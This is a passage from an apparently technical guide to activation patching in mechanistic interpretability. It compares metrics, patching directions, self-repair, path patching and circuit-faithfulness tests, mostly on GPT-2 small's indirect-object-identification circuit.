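Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer, such as IOI's Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 by replacing it, they detected both heads with logit difference and KL divergence, but did not detect 11.10 with probability.

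In the corrupted run, the original IO has an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. The effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and a negative head counted as detected only if its effect was below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Restoring 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining probability, but detection required removing nine-tenths. Noise leaves the IO's probability at 0.13, so negative heads can lower it by more, and the probability metric detected both of them.

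A stronger corruption leaves the probability of the correct name almost no room to fall. Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, turning "John and Mary … John" into "Alice and Bob … Carol", and the probability of "Mary" fell to about 0.0005. Probability then detected neither Negative Name Mover, while logit difference still could. This is a problem for probability as a metric because changing all the names is otherwise a good way to trace everything that matters for the task.

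When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead, probability again missed both negative heads, whether they used replacement or noise. KL divergence missed them too. The floor at zero probability can't explain this second result, because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability, which can keep falling as the probability approaches zero. The three ordinary Name Movers may have had such large effects that they raised the detection threshold. Switching from probability to KL doesn't guarantee that negative components will appear.

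### When logit difference gives a false positive

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it cancels effects shared by both answers. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. It helps the model continue "gave a drink to" with a name, but not choose between "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes the head's contribution, whereas the probability of "Mary" would include it.

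Logit difference is also sensitive to small contributions. On the Python documentation task, under replacement, probability flagged two heads and KL flagged three, while logit difference flagged seven. Of the extra heads, only 0.5 belongs to the circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed for this task. The other four may be minor contributors or noise.

A more serious problem is that the logit difference can rise even when a patch restores none of the clean behaviour. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so anything that damages the model's output tends to bring the two answers' logits closer together. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that only flattens the output gives a difference of 0 and scores (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour.

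The table compares this patch with one that does restore part of the answer. In the clean, corrupted and half-restored runs, "Paris" and "Rome" have a combined probability of 0.84. In the flattened run, all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens are equally likely.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Half restored | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P("Paris") | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.00002 |
| P("Rome") | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.00002 |
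| Logit difference | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised effect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| log P("Paris") | −0.2 | −3.2 | −0.9 | −10.8 |
| KL from the clean run | 0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | more than 8 |

Measuring the two answers separately distinguishes the two patches. A patch that restores the behaviour raises "Paris", whereas the flattening patch lowers "Rome" without raising "Paris", which in this example also falls. Log probabilities are safer for this check than raw logits, which have no fixed zero point. An experimenter who uses raw logits can first subtract their mean over the vocabulary to give them a common baseline.

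Some components may work by suppressing wrong answers, so a drop in a wrong answer's logit isn't always a sign of damage. In part of their study, Rios-Sialer and colleagues score each option's logit separately to distinguish components that promote an answer from those that inhibit it.

Flattening can result from an ordinary step in a transformer, which rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. If a patch adds a large vector unrelated to the task, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream, including the evidence for "Rome".

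Checking the answers separately also has limits. Heimersheim and Nanda list log probability and probability as free of this false positive, but that is not always true when the damage is mild, as it is when the damage is severe. Suppose ten other tokens share the remaining 0.16 of probability in the corrupted run, and a patch halves all the differences between logits. The probability of "Paris" rises from 0.04 to about 0.08 because the probability of "Rome" falls so much. The KL divergence from the clean run also falls, from 2.3 to about 1.5. Every metric except rank and accuracy then shows some recovery, though the patch adds no information about the Eiffel Tower.

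The remedy is a control patch. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied how three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". They patched the residual stream at one layer and counted how often the answer flipped, including a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together kept a probability of at least 0.30. That rule would reject the flattened run in the table and accept the half-restored one.

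Thavarasa and Sukumar also patched in a random vector of matching size and, separately, the residual stream from an unrelated prompt. With the 0.30 rule in place, these flipped the answer about 2% and 4% of the time in the model they examined most closely, compared with nearly 100% for the patch of interest. This is convincing evidence that the main result doesn't come from general damage. But the rule applies only to the flips, not to the normalised logit difference they also report. Anyone who relies on a graded score should run the same controls with that score to see how much "recovery" an irrelevant patch produces.

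### What KL divergence adds

Logit difference compares only two tokens, whereas KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean run's, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which wrong answer matters. KL divergence also penalises overshooting, which can look like success under logit difference. If a patch makes the model prefer "Mary" more strongly than it does on the clean prompt, the normalised logit difference goes above 1.

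The choice of metric matters most when an algorithm searches for a circuit by optimising the metric. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, which tries removing connections from a network one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the metric worsens by less than a set threshold.

When an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference on IOI, a single run produced subgraphs with values from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model averages about 3.6. Some small subgraphs reached more than 15, so they were better at the task than the model whose behaviour they were supposed to explain. A subgraph can easily outperform the model by leaving out the parts that hurt performance, and ACDC did not find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold when it maximised logit difference. With KL divergence and a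 low threshold it did find them, along with many heads that are not in the published circuit.

Conmy and colleagues compared metrics by measuring how well each one separated the connections in published circuits from all other connections, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The task-specific metric was logit difference for IOI and the documentation task, and a difference in probabilities for the task about years.

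| Task | ACDC with KL | ACDC with the task's own metric | Gradient-based method with KL | Gradient-based method with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Years (greater-than) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

KL divergence is far better for ACDC on two of the three tasks, and Conmy and colleagues call it the least flawed of the metrics they tried. But the gradient-based method, which estimates each component's importance instead of removing connections in turn, did slightly better with the task's own metric on all three. The advantage of KL divergence therefore seems to depend on the search method. The published circuits used to judge the results are also imperfect standards.

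KL divergence counts every deviation in the output distribution, including many that have nothing to do with the task. On clean IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives IO a probability of 0.48, so about half of the probability lies on other tokens. A component that only shifts probability between "the" and "his" changes the KL divergence, even though it doesn't affect how the model chooses between John and Mary.

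KL also doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. On the years task under replacement, it was the only metric in Zhang and Nanda's comparison that identified head 10.7, with a negative effect. The head is one of IOI's Negative Name Movers, so it may be lowering the probability of the right answer here too. It may also be changing the probabilities of tokens that aren't years. One would have to look at the individual tokens to find out.

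KL divergence also becomes infinite if a token's probability rounds to zero in the patched run but not in the clean run. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had numerical trouble with KL and used a difference in probabilities instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averages the two values. It can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), which prevents infinite scores but also makes the metric saturate when two outputs are very different.

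### Using several metrics together

| Metric | Good at detecting | Can miss | Can falsely report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Patches that make the right answer likely | Small contributions when the answer is very unlikely or nearly certain, and negative components when the baseline is near zero | A sharp peak where the underlying effects differ only modestly, or a component that raises all plausible answers |
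| Log probability | Changes to unlikely answers | Further gains once the answer is nearly certain | A component that raises all plausible answers, or one that only lowers competitors |
| Logit difference | Partial contributions for or against the answer | Components that move both answers equally, and changes to any other token | Damage that brings the two answers closer together |
| KL divergence | Any change in the output, including overshooting | Which tokens changed, and sometimes negative components | Components that affect only tokens unrelated to the task |
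| Rank or accuracy | Whether the patch changes the answer | Contributions that don't cross the threshold | One decisive component, when it only tipped the balance |

Logit difference is the best default for exploring, but it shouldn't be the only metric. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording many metrics for every patch, since computing one takes very little compute compared with running the model. Probability is worth including despite its distortions. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) plot it alongside logits for multiple-choice questions because it shows how the answer ranks against the whole vocabulary and allows comparison between models whose logits have different scales. Datta and colleagues also score patches by logit difference, but they use the gap in probability between the model's prediction and the right answer to measure how strongly the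 model suppresses the right answer at its output.

When the metrics disagree, the pattern often suggests what to check:

- If logit difference rises but the log probability of the right answer doesn't, the patch is lowering the wrong answer. Run a control patch to see whether general damage would do the same.
- If KL changes but logit difference doesn't, find out which tokens moved. The component may affect both answers equally, or neither.
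- If probability shows a sharp peak and logit difference a gentle one, look at the baseline probability before concluding that the behaviour is concentrated in one place.
- If only accuracy singles out a component, look at how close the unpatched run was to changing its answer.

A result is more credible when different metrics agree on it, especially if they work differently. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity to a vector inside the model, and finds nearly identical maps for Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capitals. Agreement between probability and log probability is much weaker evidence, because one is the logarithm of the other.

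How an experimenter averages the scores can also change which components appear responsible, and the order of averaging can change a whole circuit's score. Datta and colleagues weight each score by its own absolute value so that many near-zero results don't dilute a few strong ones. Under this rule, a head that restores 0.4 on one prompt and nothing on nine others gets an average of 0.4, while an ordinary mean would give 0.04. Their finding that individual heads mostly restored less than 5% is more convincing because the rule favours large effects. A paper reporting a strong effect under this rule would also need to report the ordinary mean.

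## Choosing the direction of patching and how many components to patch

After fixing the prompts and the metric, an experimenter still has to choose which direction to copy activations and whether to patch one component or several per run. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. The two can pick out different parts of the model even with the same prompts, components and metric.

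### What each direction tests

Denoising patches one clean activation into a corrupted run, which lacks the behaviour. If the behaviour returns, that activation is sufficient to restore it, given everything the two prompts have in common. Noising instead patches one corrupted activation into a clean run, and if this breaks the behaviour, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with a circuit of three components, where A and B feed into C and only C connects to the output. A component's value is 1 if it carries the right signal and 0 if it doesn't. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first case, C = A AND B, so C is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

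| Patched | Denoising (the rest start at 0) | Noising (the rest start at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, breaks the behaviour |
| B | 0 AND 1 = 0, no effect | 1 AND 0 = 0, breaks the behaviour |
| A and B | 1 AND 1 = 1, restores the behaviour | 0 AND 0 = 0, breaks the behaviour |
| C | C = 1, restores the behaviour | C = 0, breaks the behaviour |

Now suppose that C = A OR B, so that either input is enough.

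| Patched | Denoising (the rest start at 0) | Noising (the rest start at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 OR 0 = 1, restores the behaviour | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |
| B | 0 OR 1 = 1, restores the behaviour | 1 OR 0 = 1, no effect |
| A and B | 1 OR 1 = 1, restores the behaviour | 0 OR 0 = 0, breaks the behaviour |
| C | C = 1, restores the behaviour | C = 0, breaks the behaviour |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR circuit, it is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who patches one component at a time in only one direction will find all three components of one circuit and only C in the other. (Heimersheim and Nanda's own text on the OR circuit writes "denoising" in two places where it means noising.)

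Both tests can also miss a component that matters. If the output depends on (A AND B) OR (D AND E), denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted, and noising A has no effect because D and E still work. Finding no effect in either test is therefore weak evidence that a component is not involved.

In one common design, the direction of patching does not affect the average normalised logit difference. Each prompt in a pair serves as the clean prompt in turn, as in the factual recall experiments of Zhang and Nanda. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt is denoising if the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one and noising if the Colosseum prompt is, but the run is the same. If the patch recovers 2 of the 8 points between the two prompts, it has restored a quarter of the preference for "Paris" or, equivalently, broken a quarter of the preference for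 "Rome". Probability can still differ between the directions, because the metric is the probability of "Paris" when this run counts as denoising and the probability of "Rome" when it counts as noising.

The direction of patching matters when the corrupted prompt is not an equal counterpart of the clean one. Examples are a noised prompt and an IOI sentence changed to "Alice and Bob … Charlie", where no name repeats and there is no indirect object to identify.

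### Sorting connections by running both directions

Patching in both directions can also suggest how components combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compared their connections. They classed connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as contributing additively.

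They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more than removing one. The double removals add evidence for the labels, but the single removals add little because the labels already depend on patches of that kind.

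The circuits also fit the heads' published roles somewhat. OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. One would expect this pattern if heads of the same class can substitute for each other.

One weakness is that each circuit depends on a cut-off, because real effects are graded. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, additive connections that fell just below the denoising cut-off will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues address this by giving both circuits the same number of connections. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the cut-offs are in the right place.

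Most methods for finding circuits use noising, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is why these methods miss parts of OR gates. If a method removes connections one by one and starts with input A of an OR gate, the output doesn't change because input B is still active, so the method leaves A out of the circuit. B is then necessary, so the method keeps it. If it had removed B first, it would have kept A instead, so two runs of the same algorithm can return different circuits.

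### The "Nobel Peace Prize" example

Heimersheim and Nanda's second example is an invented circuit in which only two components matter for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron works even though the head is still corrupted, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects everything before it in the clean run.

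The neuron is a cross-section of the circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda's term for a set of places that together intercept all the information the behaviour needs on its way to the output. A cross-section can be much smaller than the circuit, and a circuit can have several. The head's connection from "Nobel" and the neuron's connection from "Peace" form another, and restoring both also brings back "Prize". Successful denoising therefore doesn't show that an experimenter has found the whole circuit, or even most of it. To keep "Prize" while noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave three connections clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

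The result also depends on how much the corruption changes the prompt. The table shows two narrower corruptions, where X and Y are random words.

| Corrupted prompt | Denoising alone restores "Prize" | Noising alone breaks "Prize" |
|---|---|---|
| X Y | L1N42 | "Nobel", "Peace", L0H0, L1N42 |
| X Peace | "Nobel", L0H0, L1N42 | "Nobel", L0H0, L1N42 |
| Nobel Y | "Peace", L1N42 | "Peace", L1N42 |

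When only one word changes, the other input to the AND gate is already correct, so noising and denoising agree. This helps explain why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring. They say that denoising usually finds too little and noising too much, and that a narrow contrast reduces both problems. The head appears only when "Nobel" changes, which also shows that it carries that word.

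### Self-repair shrinks a component's effect

When an experimenter removes a component's contribution, later components often change in ways that partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. This matters for patching because a patch measures a component's total effect, which includes later components' responses. The component's direct effect is what its own vector adds to the logits while all other outputs stay the same.

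In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared an attention layer's direct effect with the damage from replacing its output, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the change could also disrupt later layers.

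The compensation had two sources. In the examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the earlier one was removed. Late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Such a response can change how components rank in a patch map. Suppose one component directly adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, and later components make up 70% of that contribution when noising removes it. Another component adds 0.4 and has no such backup. Noising gives effects of 0.3 and 0.4, so the component with the smaller direct contribution ranks higher.

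The shrinkage can be even greater in IOI. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled all three Name Movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%. The direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues had identified, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Disabling the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who only noised the Name Movers could easily conclude that they hardly matter.

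Self-repair varies too much for the 70% figure to be used as a constant when correcting a map. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced the outputs of single heads in several models on ordinary text. It found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount differed greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

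Part of the repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after, then for a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but the rescaling,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component responds. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

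### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue against the idea, suggested by the term "backup", that a component is idle until another one fails. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

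Most contributions changed in a nearly straight line, whereas a component that switched on would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. These 52 oppose the main signal in the intact model, and their opposition weakens as the signal does. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

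Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response, since the backup heads contributed more as more Name Movers were disabled.

I find no reason here to drop the idea of redundancy altogether.

Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task and one token position, and they chose units that write words related to truth and falsity. But if they are right, the OR gate is a poor model of many backups, which behave more like negative terms in a sum.

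Denoising may not avoid the problem either. Earlier work found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. If restoring a Name Mover makes "Mary" more likely, such a head should push "Mary" down again. The rescaling will also dampen the gain if the restored output enlarges the residual stream.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after partial repair. Conclusions about borderline components are less reliable, as are rankings by effect size.

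To look for backups, one can disable the components already known to matter and repeat the sweep. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their effect grows after the Name Movers are disabled. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), versus 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence beyond IOI name-moving is weaker. Across 12 tests on several mechanisms, this growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

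### Patching a window of layers

Patching several components at once can reveal effects that single patches miss, as the "A and B" rows of the gate tables show, but it also makes the result harder to attribute to any one component. A well-known example is the peak in factual recall that Meng and colleagues found by restoring ten adjacent MLP layers together.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of such a peak comes from restoring the layers together. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, first for a sliding window of layers at once and then for one layer at a time, and summed the single-layer effects over the same window. The table gives the ratio of the two peaks, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

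| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed single-layer peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

If the layers contributed independently to this metric, the ratios would be 1. The single-layer map had only a weak peak, at layer 15. A sharp peak in a window map may therefore come from patching several layers together rather than from the layer at the window's centre.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations but test neither. One is that restoring a window of layers blocks corrupted information. When an experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLPs in layers 16 and 17 still read a largely corrupted stream and add corrupted outputs to it. Restoring all three prevents this. The other is that several layers jointly carry out a step that none can do alone, somewhat like an AND gate.

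The metric probably widens the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 8% and each of five layers adds 0.2 to its logit, with no interaction between them. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 1.6 points, so the five single effects add up to 8 points. Restoring all five together raises it by about 11 points, or 1.4 times as much. The metric can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher across their combinations of window size, corruption and metric, and one of those metrics was logit difference. But its effect is a good reason to make the comparison in logits as well.

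Patching a window of layers also locates an effect less precisely. If a single layer produced the whole effect, a ten-layer window would show that effect wherever it included that layer. A result from a five-layer window centred on layer 16 applies to layers 14 to 18 as a group. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Following an effect along one path

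Ordinary patching shows that a component affects the output, but not which path the effect takes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for IOI, restricts a patch to chosen connections. An experimenter can measure the effect of head A on a later component B as follows.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the changed prompt, but hold all the other attention heads at their original outputs. Record the input that B receives.
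3. Run the original prompt once more, give B the recorded input, and let everything after B compute as usual.

Any change in the final output must have passed from A to B without going through another head. If B is the output, the experiment ends at step 2 and measures A's direct effect. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLPs along the way still recompute, so "direct" means that the effect passes through no other attention head.

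Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it.

| Patch | Mediation | Amplification or calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All of A | Effect | Effect |
| All of B | Effect | Effect |
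| Only the path from A to B | Effect | Effect |
| Only the path from A to the output | No effect | Effect |

The distinction also helps with self-repair. If A adds 1.0 to a logit and B responds by subtracting 0.7, patching all of A gives an effect of 0.3, the net loss to the logit when A changes. Patching only A's direct path to the logit gives 1.0, since this measures what A itself writes.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way. Their changed prompt replaced the original names with three unrelated ones. By patching each head's direct path to the logits, they found both Negative Name Movers and all three Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda missed two of those three Name Movers in their main IOI maps. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-Inhibition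 Heads, which influence the answer through the Name Movers.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with cheap, coarse patches and leave the most specific ones until there are only a few candidates.

1. Patch the residual stream at each layer and token position to find roughly where the relevant information is. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, this takes 180 runs per pair of prompts in each direction.

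2. Patch individual heads and MLP layers in both directions, with the same prompts and metric. If a component appears only under noising, try denoising it together with other candidates, since it may need a partner. If it appears only under denoising, try noising it together with components that seem to do the same job.

3. If the single-layer effects are weak, patch small windows. Plot the summed single-layer effects beside the joint ones, so that readers can see how much the window adds.

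4. Disable the strongest components together and repeat the noising sweep. Heads whose effects grow are possible backups. Repeat this with a different set of components of similar importance, because any large disruption may change the effects of other heads. Gong and colleagues did this with 16 sets of three heads that caused similar damage to the Name Movers, and the score for finding the backups fell from 0.94 to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

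5. Use path patching to work out how the remaining components connect, starting at the output and moving backwards. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the number is larger still if one treats queries, keys and values separately, so it helps to know which receiving heads matter before testing what feeds them.

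## Testing a whole circuit and choosing what replaces the rest

A patch map shows what happens when one component changes and the rest of the model keeps working. To call a small group of components a circuit is to claim that it produces the behaviour while the rest of the model contributes nothing specific to the prompt. High scores on a patch map don't establish this, so the circuit needs to be tested as a whole. Researchers assemble circuits from single-site measurements, but *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that such measurements can't in general support that use.

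In the usual test, an experimenter runs the clean prompt, overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. For IOI, *MechRL* (2026) replaces the activation on every connection outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted run, so that only the circuit can carry information about which name is right. The circuit is more faithful the closer the output stays to the full model's.

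### How to score what survives

Wang and colleagues scored their IOI circuit by the share of the logit difference it kept:

faithfulness = 100% × LD_circuit / LD_model

At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. Above 100% it favours that name more strongly, and below 0% it favours the wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also subtract a baseline:

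faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_empty) / (LD_model − LD_empty)

LD_empty comes from a run with every component replaced. The two formulas can give considerably different results when the replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the logit difference is 4 for the model, 2 for the circuit and −4 for the empty circuit, the first formula gives 50% and the second gives 75%.

The baseline only works if it replaces the same parts of the model as the circuit test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a circuit of MLP neurons against a run that replaces all attention heads and neurons. But the circuit run leaves the attention heads and the first 16 layers of MLPs intact, so a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

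Researchers also disagree about whether a score above 100% is good. It is good if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but not if the aim is to explain what the model does. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and use a separate score for each aim. The first score is the area under the curve, and the second is the area between the curve and 100%.

### Zeros, means and other prompts

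| Replacement | What goes into the component | What it deletes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Nothing |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a reference set of prompts | What varies across the set | What is constant across the set |
| Resampling | The component's activation on another prompt | What differs between the two prompts | What the two prompts share, plus information specific to the other prompt |

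Every IOI prompt ends where a name should come next, so a component that makes names in general more likely may write nearly the same vector on every prompt. Replacing its output with zeros removes that contribution. Resampling from another IOI prompt or using the mean over IOI prompts keeps it, but using a mean over ordinary web text would mostly remove it.

Each replacement has drawbacks. Zero is an arbitrary value, and a component may never output anything close to it. A mean can be just as unusual. If a component represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, which represents no day. Resampling uses a value that the component does take, but it brings in evidence for a different answer.

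*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a clear example of this last problem. A model with 2.8 billion parameters had to name an athlete's sport out of three. Replacing all the model's activations with their means gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations resampled from another prompt gave 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Neither run had any information about the right athlete, so the gap comes entirely from what the resampled activations added.

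### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in a circuit test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or smaller units |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, another prompt's activation, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones |
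| Direction | Destroy the clean signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, including those by Vig, Meng, Wang, Conmy and their colleagues, and found that no two matched on all six choices, though some came close. For example, a study of the task about years and a study of athletes' sports differ only in the token positions they patch.

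The direction of patching and the set of patched components together determine what the test measures. An experimenter can check whether a circuit is sufficient by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run, or by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. When the circuit is restored, clean information can still leave it and reach the output through connections that the circuit doesn't include. Corrupting everything outside the circuit blocks those routes, so it is the stricter test.

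An edge test changes only chosen connections, as path patching does, while a node test overwrites a head's output for all later components. In a node test, one head in the circuit can therefore pass information to another even if the circuit has no connection between them.

Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues originally replaced node activations with means, leaving each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. They computed the means from prompts with three unrelated names, using about seven prompts per sentence template. The circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in this test.

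| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Patch at all token positions | Lower |
| Take the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
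| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Higher |

Some variants scored above 100% and others below 0%. With such a score, Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit, and might have included different connections. The median above 100% is a particular problem because it comes from the variant that best matches their hypothesis, which specified the circuit by its edges and token positions. Miller and colleagues don't explain why the edge test scores higher. One possibility is that it cuts connections between circuit heads that normally suppress the right answer.

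A mean over more prompts carries less accidental information about particular prompts, which fits the finding that means score higher than resampling. The average of n independent activations varies around the true mean with 1/n of the variance of a single activation, and resampling is the case n = 1. With seven prompts, the standard deviation is still about 38% of a single activation's, so some of that information remains.

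The order of the names matters for other circuits too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on prompts with the indirect object first scored −0.12 on such prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the subject first.

### Averages and single prompts

The order of averaging looks like a technicality, but it can change the score more than the choice of circuit does. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. The alternative is to take a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose there are three prompts:

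| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Percentage recovered | 75% | 75% | 1,000% | 383% |

Wang and colleagues' method gives 2.33 / 2.7, or 86%, and the alternative gives 383%. The third prompt barely affects the first result but dominates the second, because the model has almost no preference on that prompt. Averaging first is more stable, though it can hide prompts where the circuit fails.

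Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Near-zero denominators probably explain the extreme scores, but they are less likely to explain the spread in the middle half, since GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name by a wide margin. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it does too well offset prompts where it does badly. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

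They found similar problems with the circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak proposed for the Python documentation task. Replacing edges with their means gave a much better score than resampling them. Scores also fell when they limited the circuit to its specified token positions, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

### A model whose algorithm is known

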